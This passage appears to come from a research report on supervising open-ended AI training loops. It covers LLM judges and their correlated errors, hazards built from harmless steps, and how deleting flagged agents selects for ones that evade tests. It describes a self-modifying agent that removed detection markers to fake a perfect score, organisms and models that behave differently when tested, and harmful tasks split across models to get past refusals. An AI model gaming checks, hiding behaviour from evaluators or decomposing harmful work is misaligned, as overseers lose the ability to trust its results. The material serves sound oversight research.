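At the end of the 5,000 rounds, about 20% of proposals still counted as new. The average over the whole run was $1{,}330/5{,}000\approx27\%$, so the rate had fallen only slowly. If it stayed at 20%, another 1,000 rounds would add about 200 tasks. The archive was therefore far from a complete list of what GPT-4o could do, even by the scientist's standard for what counts as new.

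A rate near zero wouldn't prove that the search was complete either, because the scientist model might be unable to generate new kinds of task. When Lu and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 3.5 as the scientist for the same subject, it found 2,873 tasks in 46 groups. Many were odd interdisciplinary exercises, such as designing languages for alien species. Three shorter runs with GPT-4o as the scientist had produced similar collections of tasks, so repeating a search with the same scientist is a poor way to find missed tasks.

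The 20% figure also depends on the filter. A lenient filter could keep accepting small variations forever, while a strict one could reject a dangerous skill because it resembles a harmless one. Reading the harmless task and the dangerous one side by side might be the only way to notice the difference.

None of the 25 groups was about cyber attacks or weapons. The scientist was told to look for surprising capabilities and failures in general, so a supervisor would have to ask for potentially dangerous ones. The experiments also used questions with a single text answer, whereas agents in a loop use tools over many steps. Testing agents in a sandbox would cost far more than $0.10 per round. Even at that price, 5,000 rounds cost more than two $200 full tests in the example run, so supervisors might explore one new agent a day and reuse the resulting tasks on others.

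### From interesting to hazardous

The "interestingly new" filter comes from research on choosing training tasks. An agent can learn endless variations of the same thing, such as rearranging silverware, and mathematical measures of novelty tend to reward this. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) instead used a language model to predict which tasks people would find interesting, and multiplied the chance of selecting a task by 0.001 if it was predicted to be boring.

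They tested the idea in Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. The tasks included 15 interesting ones, 90 repetitive ones such as collecting seven pieces of wood, and 1,023 that the agent could never complete. These are the numbers of tasks the agent learned:

| How the next task was chosen | All learnable tasks (105) | Interesting tasks (15) |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 4 | 3 |
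| By how fast the agent was improving | 55 | 9 |
| By improvement and the model's opinion | 82 | 14 |

The model's choices worked almost as well as a filter given the right answers. But Zhang and colleagues had themselves written a clear definition of "boring" for Crafter. The later system *OMNI-EPIC* (2024) added a check that compares each newly written task with the most similar tasks in the archive. Lu and colleagues' filter works in much the same way.

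A supervisor can use this design to look for hazards by changing what the judge is asked. When a novelty signal flags a behaviour, the judge gets the raw log, the nearest known examples and a description of what the agent can access. It estimates how likely the behaviour is to contribute to serious harm and how bad the harm could be, then explains how the harm would happen. People investigate the cases with the highest estimates. The judge has to give an explanation because people can't check a score on its own.

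This job is harder than the one in OMNI. No perfect filter exists for dangers nobody has thought of, so supervisors can't directly measure how many the judge misses. They could get a rough idea by removing one known hazard from the judge's instructions and checking whether the judge still flags examples of it. If it doesn't, it will probably miss other unlisted hazards too.

### How judge models go wrong

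LLM judges make a fair number of mistakes even when the question is simple. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges could tell if agents had completed tasks on a phone. Depending on the model and method, the judges misjudged 9% to 24% of 931 runs. Some models tended to reject successful runs, while others tended to accept failed ones. Some runs were hard to judge, since pairs of human annotators initially agreed only 88.4% of the time. Giving the judge 48 screenshots instead of only the last one raised accuracy by 2.4 to 7 percentage points, which is a good reason not to judge an agent by its final state alone.

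The wording of the rules can also affect an LLM safety judge's verdicts. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, rewrote a safety policy without changing its meaning, for example by moving the exceptions to the front. This reversed up to 9.1% of verdicts on agents' logs, beyond the normal variation between runs. Between 18% and 43% of the reversals concerned clear-cut cases. A frontier model had no more reversals than normal variation would produce. These results are a reason to freeze the wording of a tripwire judge's instructions, since a change in the number of reports may otherwise come from an edit to the prompt.

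The accuracy of LLM judges also depends on the type of harm. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) finds that judges are better at recognising explicit harm, such as violence, than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance. Unlisted hazards are unlikely to be explicit, so judges may be more likely to miss them.

Using several judges seems like an obvious remedy, but they tend to make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. If $k$ judges have an average correlation of $\bar\phi$ between their errors, they are worth about

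$$k_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

independent judges. With a correlation of 0.391, the nine judges were worth only

$$\frac{9}{1+8\times0.391}\approx2.2.$$

All nine judges were wrong on 51 questions, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such question. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time. Kohli estimates that a majority vote of independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong about 9% of the time.

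Judges can also share errors with the agents they judge. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models both got a four-option question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time on one leaderboard, compared with 33% expected by chance. A judge that shares an agent's mistake will mark it as correct. The same paper found that judges overrated models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that judges favour models similar to themselves.

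This is a serious problem for a loop in which every agent runs on the same model. If the model doesn't recognise that looking up the finished fix is cheating, its agents may do it and a judge built on it may approve. A judge from another company should help somewhat, but better models won't necessarily solve the problem. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models made more similar errors, even across companies. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) finds that two kinds of judge made correlated errors, and that the correlation remained when the researchers switched to each vendor's higher tier.

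Most of this evidence about shared errors comes from questions with short answers, and none comes from hazard estimates in an open-ended loop, where the size of the effect could be quite different. Until somebody measures it there, it would be unwise to treat agreement between judges as strong evidence that an agent is safe.

### Twenty-six reports a day

Suppose the loop produces 500 new behaviours a day, of which one is dangerous. The judge catches 90% of dangerous behaviours and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. On an average day, it reports

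$$1\times0.90+499\times0.05\approx0.9+25=25.9$$

behaviours, so people get about 26 reports, of which about one is real. A given report has only a 3.5% chance of being real, even though the judge is right about 95% of the time. This is the base-rate effect: when dangerous behaviours are rare, even a small error rate on the harmless ones produces most of the reports.

The judge is still useful, because it saves people from reading the other 474 behaviours. At ten minutes each, reviewing 26 reports takes a little over four hours a day. But a reviewer who has dismissed 25 reports will probably dismiss the next one too quickly.

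Improving the judge's catch rate doesn't help much with the workload:

| Judge | Reports a day | Chance that a report is real |
|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 5% | 25.9 | 3.5% |
| Catches 99%, wrongly flags 5% | 25.9 | 3.8% |
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 1% | 5.9 | 15% |

A second judge could check the first one's reports. If it had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first judge's, about two reports a day would remain, and 39% of them would be real. But if it repeated half of the first judge's false alarms, more than 12 false reports a day would remain, and only about one report in 15 would be real even if it confirmed every real one. Requiring both judges to agree also means that a dangerous behaviour goes unreported if either of them misses it.

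It may be better to group the reports by similarity and have a person read a few from each group. Zhong and colleagues needed less than ten minutes of reading per discovery, partly because the map grouped many similar actions together.

The assumed catch rate is optimistic for unlisted dangerous behaviours. In one of Zhong and colleagues' experiments, the best judge caught 86% of cheating runs while wrongly flagging 5% of honest ones, but it had been told to look for cheating. If a judge caught only 20% of the dangerous behaviours that nobody had described to it, people would read about 126 reports for every real one they found. Because the other 80% would never reach them, a random sample of the unflagged behaviours also needs checking.

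### Turning a find into a test

Once a person confirms that a new behaviour is dangerous, it no longer belongs to the unlisted kinds. Supervisors can add it to the battery:

1. Write down the general method the agent used, and what access it needed.
2. Build several sandbox tasks in which the method would work, with different files and settings, so that the test detects the skill and not one memorised example.
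3. Score the tasks with a program where possible, since a judge missed or misunderstood this behaviour before.
4. Check that the agent that showed the behaviour passes, and that an early ancestor without the skill fails.
5. Set a hazard level, a trigger level and an action, then run the test on the archive.

The first step is to search the stored logs for the same pattern, because this costs almost nothing. The next is to test the agent's ancestors and descendants, and then every other archived agent, since unrelated agents may have found the same method on their own or had the skill without ever using it. If the new test costs $2 per agent, testing all 5,000 agents costs $10,000, or one day's testing budget in the example run.

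Automatically invented tasks are easy to reuse on other systems. Lu and colleagues ran all 1,330 tasks from the GPT-4o experiment on a weaker model, Llama3-8B, without changing the instructions or scoring, and found that it lagged furthest behind on multi-step reasoning.

A discovery in Commit0 shows why the retest should be broad. The benchmark asks agents to rewrite code that its designers have removed, but the original code was still in the project's history. Hodoscope drew attention to one model, MiniMax-M2.5, that was copying it. After the maintainers removed the history, they scored the models again:

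| Model | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 50.0% | 18.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 25.0% | 12.5% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 62.5% | 50.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Reasoner | 31.2% | 18.8% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 18.8% | 6.2% |

All the scores are multiples of one sixteenth, so there were probably only 16 tasks, and a fall of 12.5 points is a difference of two tasks. Chance could explain some of the smaller falls, but MiniMax-M2.5 lost well over half its score. The maintainers might not have suspected the other four models if they had retested only the one that stood out.

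Supervisors may also want to add the find to the judge's instructions as an example. Zhong and colleagues tried this with six examples of cheating. Two weaker judges improved, but the share of cheating runs that the strongest judge caught at a 5% false-alarm rate fell from 86% to 58%. They suggest that the examples may have focused it too narrowly on those tricks. Before replacing the old instructions, supervisors should test both versions on cases that weren't used to write either one, including hazards that don't resemble the new find.

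## Dangerous capabilities built from harmless steps

A dangerous skill can grow out of skills that were harmless, useful for something else and unlike the final result. Supervisors who confirm that an agent has a dangerous skill may therefore find no warning signs when they look back through its ancestors. A tripwire that tests only for the finished skill gives no warning until some agent has it.

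### Ancestors that looked irrelevant

The theory of stepping stones comes from research on novelty search. *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty* (Lehman and Stanley, 2008) argues that rewarding progress towards an objective can prevent a search from reaching it. For example, a robot in a maze might score higher the closer it gets to the exit. If the route to the exit first leads away from it, the search will keep robots that drive into a dead end near the exit and discard those that set off in the right direction. *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation* (Woolley and Stanley, 2011) reports that novelty search, which ignores the distance and rewards only new behaviour, solves such mazes more often and more quickly.

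Stanley says in *The Picbreeder Experiment* that once a search has used up the simple behaviours, anything new has to be more complex. A loop that rewards only novelty may therefore produce more capable agents even though nobody is scoring capability.

The best-known example is Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A small network of mathematical functions drew each picture. Visitors chose one or more of 15 pictures as parents, and the site made new variations of them. Anyone could continue from a picture someone else had published, much as a loop continues from its archive.

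One lineage produced a convincing image of a skull after 74 generations. Its ancestors looked like a crescent, a donut and a dish, and users had picked each because it appealed to them in its own right. Stanley bred an image of a car by accident. He was trying to breed more alien faces from one that another user had made, but the eyes moved down and became wheels.

Woolley and Stanley tested whether the same software could find such pictures on purpose. They chose six pictures from the site as targets and replaced the human visitor with a score for resemblance to the target. Each target got 20 runs of up to 30,000 generations, with 150 candidates per generation:

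| Target | Generations on Picbreeder | Successful runs out of 20 | Average generations when successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple pattern | 1 | 14 | 3,774 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 | 3,500 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 | 4,840 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 | – |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 | – |
| Skull | 74 | 0 | – |

The score seems to have been reasonable. When the researchers supplied the right network structure for the simple pattern, leaving only five numbers to tune, 19 of 20 runs succeeded. They argue that a more accurate measure of resemblance would have done worse, because it would have given the crescent and the dish even lower scores.

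An alarm that ranks agents by how closely they resemble a known hazard uses the same kind of score, and would not have flagged the crescent. Watching every crescent wouldn't help much either, because hardly any crescents lead to skulls.

Later work is a little more encouraging for supervisors. For *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026), Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues reran Picbreeder with AI models choosing the pictures. One human-bred lineage had reached a car through a face, an eye and a frog. An AI-bred lineage started with an abstract bird, which the model titled "Chrome Bird" according to the project page, *The AI Picbreeder Experiment* (2026), and reached a car through a car seat, a dashboard and a hood ornament. Someone who saw the dashboard might have guessed that a car would follow. If loops driven by language models generally take such small steps, their lineages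 will be easier to predict than the original Picbreeder's. However, this compares only two lineages, and pictures may be a poor guide to skills.

Earle and colleagues also note that other methods have had more success with Picbreeder pictures as targets. Adding quality-diversity search helps, and ordinary neural-network training works well when researchers fix the network's structure in advance. The skull was hard to reach by one kind of search, so a supervisor shouldn't assume a dangerous skill is out of reach just because one loop failed to find it.

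### Why a combined skill can appear suddenly

A skull doesn't need a crescent, since another lineage might get there by a different route. Some dangerous tasks, however, have parts that every route needs. If a task needs $k$ parts, an agent succeeds at each with probability $p$, and the parts are independent, then it completes the whole task with probability

$$P=p^k.$$

For a task with ten parts, this gives:

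| Success at each part | Success at the whole task | Gain in the whole if each part improves by 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2.8% | 0.4 points |
| 90% | 34.9% | 4.1 points |
| 97% | 73.7% | 8.0 points |

Suppose a dangerous task has ten independent steps. An agent that succeeds at each step 70% of the time is fairly competent at the steps, but it looks almost harmless on the full task because it would complete it only about 3% of the time. It would have about a 56% chance of failing all of 20 attempts. If its success rate on each step rose by only 27 points, to 97%, it would become dangerous, completing the full task about 74% of the time.

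This can make the safety margin too small. With a hazard level of 50%, an elicitation gap of 10 points and growth of 1 point a day, weekly testing led to a trigger of 30%. An agent that scores 30% has a true success rate of 40%, which corresponds to about 91% on each of ten parts. If each part improves by 1 point a day, the agent reaches the hazard level two days later, but testing and responding can take up to ten days. To leave the full ten days, the trigger would have to be set at a true success rate of 16%, or a measured rate of about 6%. At that point the agent succeeds at each part 83% of the time, which is much easier to measure than a 6% success rate on the whole task.

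Retries can produce an even faster jump. Suppose an agent succeeds at each part of a ten-part task 70% of the time, and a descendant can notice a failure and try again, up to three attempts per part. If the attempts are independent, its success at each part rises to $1-0.3^3=97.3\%$, and its success at the whole task rises from 2.8% to 76%. A small code change could do this without making the agent any better at a single attempt. Some tasks don't allow retries, because a failed step raises an alarm or destroys something the agent needs.

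The steps of a real task are rarely independent. An agent that understands a system well enough for one step will probably do better at the next. Its success at the whole task may therefore be higher than $p^k$, the rate for $k$ independent steps that each succeed with probability $p$, and may rise less steeply as $p$ increases. Supervisors should measure the whole task as well as its steps.

In an early experiment, Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) found this kind of jump in image generators. For *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, they trained small models on pictures of circles or triangles that were red or blue and large or small. The training pictures covered only some of the eight combinations, and the researchers then asked the models for the others. By about the 20th pass through the data, the models could draw combinations that differed from a training example in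 one property. The ability to draw the small blue triangle, which differed in two, appeared suddenly at around the 40th pass.

When the researchers added the model's scores for shape, colour and size, progress looked smooth. They also multiplied the scores, because a correct picture needs all three, and that result stayed low and then jumped. The model had learned shape and size earlier, and the jump came when it learned colour.

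Okawa and colleagues also give a formula for how long such combinations take. If a model has a chance $q$ of learning each of $n$ abilities at every step, and never forgets one, the chance that it has all of them after $t$ steps is

$$P=\left(1-(1-q)^t\right)^n.$$

With $q=5\%$, it takes 14 steps to reach a 50% chance of having all the required abilities if there is only one, 53 if there are ten, and 97 if there are a hundred. Going from ten abilities to a hundred less than doubles the time, so a long list of requirements offers less protection than it seems to.

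These models were tiny, and the pattern only partly held when the researchers switched to photographs of faces. They present the pattern only as a hypothesis about large models. The formula also does not account for how one ability often helps with the next in an open-ended loop.

### Models and skills that are safe alone

A single agent doesn't have to do every part of a dangerous task. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) paired strong models that refuse harmful requests with weaker ones that mostly comply but lack the ability to carry them out. The strong model did only steps that were harmless in themselves, and the weak model did the rest. As a control, each model also attempted the task alone, both in one go and in parts.

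On 300 requests for code with a deliberate security flaw, the pair of models with the largest gain succeeded 43% of the time. Neither model alone succeeded more than about 3% of the time, even when it split the task into parts, so the gain came from combining them. On a set of hacking tasks, the best pair succeeded 22% of the time, compared with 11% for the best single model. Using a stronger model in either role tended to raise the success rate.

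The title slightly overstates the result, because some of the weak models weren't safe alone. Without help, two of them succeeded at about a quarter of the requests for flawed code. The researchers also relied on GPT-4 to judge success.

Later studies found similar effects with newer models. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) found that harmless-looking requests added up to substantial help with questions that strong models refuse and weak ones can't answer. The paper suggests judging a user's sequence of requests instead of each one separately. In *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026), six of the seven agents tested refused 88% to 96% of harmful tasks but only 6% to 17% of the same tasks when they were split into pieces. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and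 colleagues, 2026) found that training an open model on a safeguarded model's harmless answers closed about 40% of the gap between the two models on a hazardous capability.

In all of these experiments, somebody set out to do harm and divided up the work. An open-ended training loop has no such adversary, but selection will keep a useful combination of skills even if nobody planned it. The loop's archive may also contain both careful and careless agents, since harmless experience can make an agent less safe.

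### Counting the combinations

Many loops let agents share skills through a common library. Suppose that the library holds 300 skills and that supervisors have tested each one separately. The number of pairs is

$$\binom{300}{2}=\frac{300\times299}{2}=44{,}850,$$

and the number of triples is

$$\binom{300}{3}=\frac{300\times299\times298}{6}=4{,}455{,}100.$$

At $200 per test, testing every pair would cost about $9 million and every triple about $890 million. Adding one more skill to the library would create 300 more pairs and 44,850 more triples to test.

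Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Skills Collide*, examined pairs of skills from a public registry for AI agents. They labelled each skill with what it can do, such as reading files or sending data over the network, and listed ten forbidden combinations. Of 1,520 skills, 651 passed individually. An automatic check flagged 22% of the 211,575 possible pairs of these 651 skills.

Based on a human review of 200 cases, Wang and colleagues estimate that only 18% of flagged cases are real risks. That still suggests roughly 8,600 risky pairs, or 4% of all pairs, in a library where every skill had passed when checked on its own.

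Whether an agent did harm depended on the model. With one set of skill pairs, one model attempted the harmful action in all 39 trials, while another refused outright. In a control experiment, compliance was highest when the agent had no extra skills. The skill combinations therefore affect an agent's capabilities more than its willingness to do harm.

### Covering more with fewer tests

Supervisors can cover every pair without testing each one separately, because one agent can have many skills at once. Divide the 300 skills into 20 groups of 15, and give the agent two groups in each run. Any two skills are either in the same group or in two groups that some run combines, so

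$$\binom{20}{2}=190$$

runs cover all 44,850 pairs. At $200 each, they cost $38,000, or about four days of the testing budget.

The saving is very large, but these runs include only about 14% of the triples. Covering all of them the same way, with 30 groups of 10 and three groups per run, takes 4,060 runs and costs $812,000. Including two skills in the same run also doesn't guarantee that the agent will use them together. An agent with 30 skills may use only four of them, so the tasks need to encourage it to combine the others, and the supervisors should log which skills it used together.

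A dependency graph records which skills call which others, so the search can be limited to combinations that agents use. If each of the 300 skills calls three others on average, the graph has 900 links and about 2,700 chains of three skills, compared with millions of possible triples. The graph also helps if developers later have to remove a shared skill.

Calls are only some of the links, though. Xie, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition*, also count cases where one skill's output changes how the agent uses another. They define the risk of a path $\pi$ through the graph, in a given task $h$, as

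$$r_\pi(h)=a_\pi(h)\,q_\pi(h),$$

where $a_\pi(h)$ is the probability that the agent takes the path and $q_\pi(h)$ is the probability that the path then leads to harm. If an agent takes a path in 20% of runs and half of those end badly, the risk is 10%.

Xie and colleagues tested such paths in sandboxes and counted only actual changes to the simulated environment. In one experiment, skills that found things and skills that acted on them caused almost no harm separately, but combining them caused harm in 33.6% of runs. In another experiment, notes from an advisory skill raised the rate at which agents approved risky actions from 15.7% to 27.0%, apparently because the agents treated advice as permission. A graph of calls could miss this link between advice and approval. Any graph of past behaviour also misses combinations that no agent has tried yet, a serious gap when the loop rewards novelty.

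The remaining option is to work backwards from each hazard and list the precursor skills that every known route to it needs. For self-replication, the list might include obtaining computing power, copying the agent's own files and keeping the copy running. Supervisors test these skills separately and count how many an agent has. An agent can't succeed at the whole task more often than it succeeds at the weakest necessary skill, so the skill that agents still lack is the most informative one to track.

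A precursor list covers combinations of any size and gives a warning before the finished skill appears. But people have to write the list, so it will include the steps of a known attack and miss the equivalent of the crescent, and a new route may avoid the listed parts. For a run like the example, a reasonable plan might combine a precursor list for each hazard with regular checks of all pairs, and use the dependency graph to choose which longer chains to test.

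### What groups of agents can do

Testing agents one at a time can also miss what they can do together. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) describes agents that together reached milestones none could have reached alone.

A simple calculation shows how large the difference could be. Take ten agents and a task with ten parts. Each agent succeeds 97% of the time at its own speciality and 30% of the time at everything else. Alone, any of them completes the task with probability

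$$0.97\times0.3^9\approx0.00002,$$

or about once in 50,000 attempts. If each does its speciality and the handovers work perfectly, the group succeeds 74% of the time. Numbers help even without specialists. If 300 identical agents each have an independent 1% chance of finding a solution and one success is enough for all of them, the group succeeds about 95% of the time.

The example archive contains about 12.5 million pairs of agents, so supervisors can't test every possible group. For each hazard, they could instead take the best archived agent for each precursor and test these agents as a team in a sandbox. At $200 per agent, a team of ten costs about $2,000. The test may underestimate the danger because the agents haven't practiced working together, or overestimate it if agents in the loop can't communicate. Developers should be slow to discount a result because the agents are isolated,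 since isolation can fail.

### Choosing which precursors to watch

Almost every useful ordinary skill is a precursor to something dangerous, so a loop that stopped for all of them would never learn anything. Kothamasu and colleagues built their harmful tasks from a catalogue of 335 actions, such as querying a database or posting a message, each neutral on its own. If the flag rate that Wang and colleagues found held for the 300-skill library, about 10,000 pairs of skills would raise a flag, most of them unnecessarily.

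But supervisors don't have to treat all precursors alike. The ones worth watching are rare among agents, specific to the hazard and close to completing it. Suppose that one lineage in 1,000 will eventually become hazardous. Every agent can read files, so that skill provides no information about which lineage it will be. A rarer skill might appear early in 60% of the hazardous lineages but only 2% of the others. For a lineage that has it, the chance of becoming hazardous is

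$$\frac{0.001\times0.6}{0.001\times0.6+0.999\times0.02}\approx2.9\%.$$

This is nearly 30 times the original chance, which is enough to justify spending $200 on a full test but not stopping the lineage. If the lineage has a second, independent precursor with the same frequencies, the chance rises to about 47%, and it seems justified to hold back the lineage's offspring until the test results arrive.

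Closeness depends on what is still missing. The following settings are only an illustration for a cyber attack with ten parts:

| What the agent can do | Agents with the skill | Parts still missing | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read and edit files | All | 9 | None |
| Find security flaws in code | 8% | 5 | Record it |
| Exploit a flaw in a practice system | 1% | 2 | Full test, and no offspring until the results arrive |
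| Complete all but one step of a practice attack | One agent | 1 | Pause the lineage |

The second skill, finding security flaws, shows why rarity isn't enough. A coding loop should produce agents that have this skill, because they need to find flaws in order to repair them.

Supervisors can't measure how often particular skills precede a dangerous capability that has never appeared, so they would have to estimate this from a harmless one. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest running an open-ended search for a while and then splitting it into copies with different random seeds, to see how far they diverge. Supervisors could do this and record which skills usually appear before a difficult but harmless programming skill. A skill that precedes it in nearly every copy is a better candidate for a precursor list than one that precedes it in only one. These results would be better than guesses, though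 they may not carry over to a dangerous skill.

Ecoffet and colleagues also propose a benchmark that could measure how much such restrictions reduce learning. It gives the search one list of cells to fill with high-scoring solutions and another in which it must never find any. If the search can fill the first list only by passing through cells on the second, the objection is right for that domain, and the developers have to either give up the skill or accept the hazard.

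When the harmless steps can be separated from the dangerous capability they build, a training loop can keep learning most of them. An agent that succeeds at each of nine steps 97% of the time and at a tenth only 5% of the time completes the whole task in 3.8% of attempts. Developers can let the agent improve at the first nine steps and put the strictest tripwire on the tenth, as long as they also check whether another agent or a new entry in the shared library could supply that step.

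## When selection favours agents that pass the tests

Even a tripwire that tests for the right skill can become ineffective if the agreed response is to delete the agent and continue training. New agents then descend from those that set off no alarm, which include both safe agents and hazardous ones the test missed. If the traits that made an agent hard to detect are inherited, each round of deletion makes the remaining hazardous agents harder to find. This can happen even if no agent intends it or knows that a test exists. Deleting the copy that took the test prevents the agent from learning from it but doesn't prevent selection, which depends only on which agents have offspring.

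### Two rounds of deletion

Suppose a loop contains 1,000 hazardous agents. The test catches 900 of them 90% of the time and the other 100 only 20% of the time. Supervisors delete every agent that it catches, and both the hazard and the difficulty of detection are inherited. Leaving out new births, these are the hazardous agents that remain:

| Rounds of deletion | Easy to detect | Hard to detect | Share that is hard to detect | Share the next round will catch |
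|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 900 | 100 | 10% | 83% |
| 1 | 90 | 80 | 47% | 57% |
| 2 | 9 | 64 | 88% | 29% |
| 3 | 1 | 51 | 98% | 21% |

A hard-to-detect agent survives each round with probability 0.8 and an easy-to-detect one with probability 0.1, so each round multiplies the ratio of hard-to-detect to easy-to-detect agents by eight. A starting ratio of 1:9 becomes 8:9 after one round and 64:9 after two.

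The falling number of alarms makes the situation look better than it is. The test catches 830 agents in the first round, 97 in the second and 21 in the third. A supervisor who still believes that it catches 83% of hazardous agents would conclude that about 25 were present before the third round, but there were actually 73.

A one-off inspection would leave the same mix of survivors, but in a training loop those survivors produce the next generation. Of the hazardous agents descended from the survivors of two rounds, 88% would be hard to detect, instead of 10%.

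All of this depends on inheritance. If every hazardous agent had the same 83% chance of being caught and luck decided which ones escaped, two rounds would leave 29 agents instead of 73, and the third round would still catch 83% of them. Real lineages are probably somewhere in between, because a child inherits most of its parent's code but luck still affects whether it is caught.

### The agent that removed the markers

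An appendix to *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) describes the clearest case from an open-ended loop. When the input got very long, the language model behind the agents sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as ordinary text, without running the tool. In one log, it reported that six software tests had passed when it hadn't run any. To have the loop fix this, the developers replaced the coding score with a score for not inventing tool results.

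To detect invented tool use, the researchers' code inserted special markers whenever a tool actually ran. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool. An agent's score, averaged over three programming tasks, could reach 1 point for avoiding such imitation, or 2 if the agent also used tools in every call to the model.

In 150 iterations, one agent reached 1.67 by partly solving the problem. Another scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications in its lineage. It had removed the markers, against explicit instructions, so the check found nothing even though the problem remained. The developers had hidden the checking code from the agents during self-modification, which made cheating less frequent but didn't prevent it.

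Sakana AI credits the discovery to the archive, which records every change and its place in the lineage. The developers could therefore find the edit that came just before the perfect score and see what it had removed. Ranking the agents by score alone would have put the cheating agent above the honest one.

A record like this helps only if somebody reads it. At ten minutes per edit, reviewing all 500 new agents in the example run would take 83 hours a day. Supervisors could instead read the edits behind all sudden improvements in a safety score, which deserve as much suspicion as sudden declines.

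The loop here selected directly on the check. An alarm that only deletes agents now and then would also create pressure to pass the check, but the pressure would be weaker.

### Organisms that stopped replicating

Researchers who evolve simulated organisms met this problem long before anyone built agents from language models. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collects 32 anecdotes from the field, including one about a system that worked much like a tripwire that deletes agents. Charles Ofria was studying how organisms cope with high mutation rates and wanted to keep them from replicating faster. After each mutation, his system tested the mutant in a separate environment and deleted it if it replicated faster than its parent.

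Replication rates stayed level for a while, then started rising again. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received them. Ofria changed the test to use random inputs, as in the normal environment. That helped, but some organisms now only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up their replication, so some of them passed by chance.

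The method that finally worked tracked replication rates along each lineage as the organisms ran, and eliminated any organism that would have out-replicated its ancestors. It still deleted organisms, but it seems to have worked because it measured the unwanted trait itself, in the environment where it mattered, instead of sampling behaviour in a separate test.

Another case involved GenProg, which repairs faulty software by evolving patches. In some experiments, it scored each candidate by comparing its output with correct answers stored in files. One candidate deleted the files, which gave it and all its peers perfect scores. In an open-ended loop, a similar accident could make the whole archive look safe, so the test and its answers have to be stored where no agent can change them.

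Repairing a test can also create a new loophole. When a researcher evolved creatures to jump, some scored well by being tall. He changed the measure to how high the creature's lowest block rose, and evolution then produced creatures that toppled over and swung that block into the air.

### Models that recognise tests

Ofria's organisms reacted to one fixed set of inputs, whereas language models can often recognise a test they have never encountered. Nolan (2025), in *‘I think you’re testing me’*, reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did this, and newer models do it more often.

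OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests by Apollo Research for deception and sabotage. In 41.1% of samples, Astra's written reasoning showed awareness that it was being tested, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning effort. At the highest effort, Astra's figure was 50.6%. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction. Tests that replayed real coding work raised less suspicion, at 9.6% for Astra and 2.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

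Anthropic instead measures awareness by examining a model's internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 reached the level at which awareness of a test appears to shape a real choice, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. In the post, cheema complains that the company's system card doesn't estimate how much this awareness changes behaviour, or in which direction.

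*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports an experiment that gave models a task with a tempting shortcut and sometimes added a sentence saying that the environment measured behaviour. The sentence cut Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work very tentative, and one blunt sentence is a much stronger clue than most tests contain.

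Models can develop this awareness without any training on safety tests. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) examined part of the reinforcement learning behind o3 that contained no alignment tasks, and found that awareness on alignment tests rose from 2% to 20.6% during that training. Schoen and Nitishinskaya warn that reasoning about graders may be "continually selected for" when developers turn the misbehaviour they catch into new tests and then work to improve the scores. This complicates the otherwise good practice of adding each newly found hazard to a battery of tests.

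A better score can also be hard to interpret. On one test that tempts a model to falsify a log, misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7% between that stage and the released o3, and reasoning about oversight and reward fell from 54.9% of samples to 2.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya couldn't yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for the right reasons or had stopped writing down its thoughts about the grader.

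These results all come from single models, not from an archive of competing agents. In a loop with a frozen model, every agent would start with that model's ability to recognise tests. Selection could still favour code, tools or memories that lead an agent to use that ability.

### What this does to propensity and capability tests

Recognition weakens a clean result on a propensity test. Suppose an agent cheats in 34% of runs when it suspects nothing and in 7% when it suspects a test. If it becomes suspicious in half of the test runs, its measured rate is

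$$0.5\times34\%+0.5\times7\%=20.5\%,$$

and a tripwire set at 25% stays silent. A bad result is more informative, although a model may also act carelessly because it believes that the scenario isn't real.

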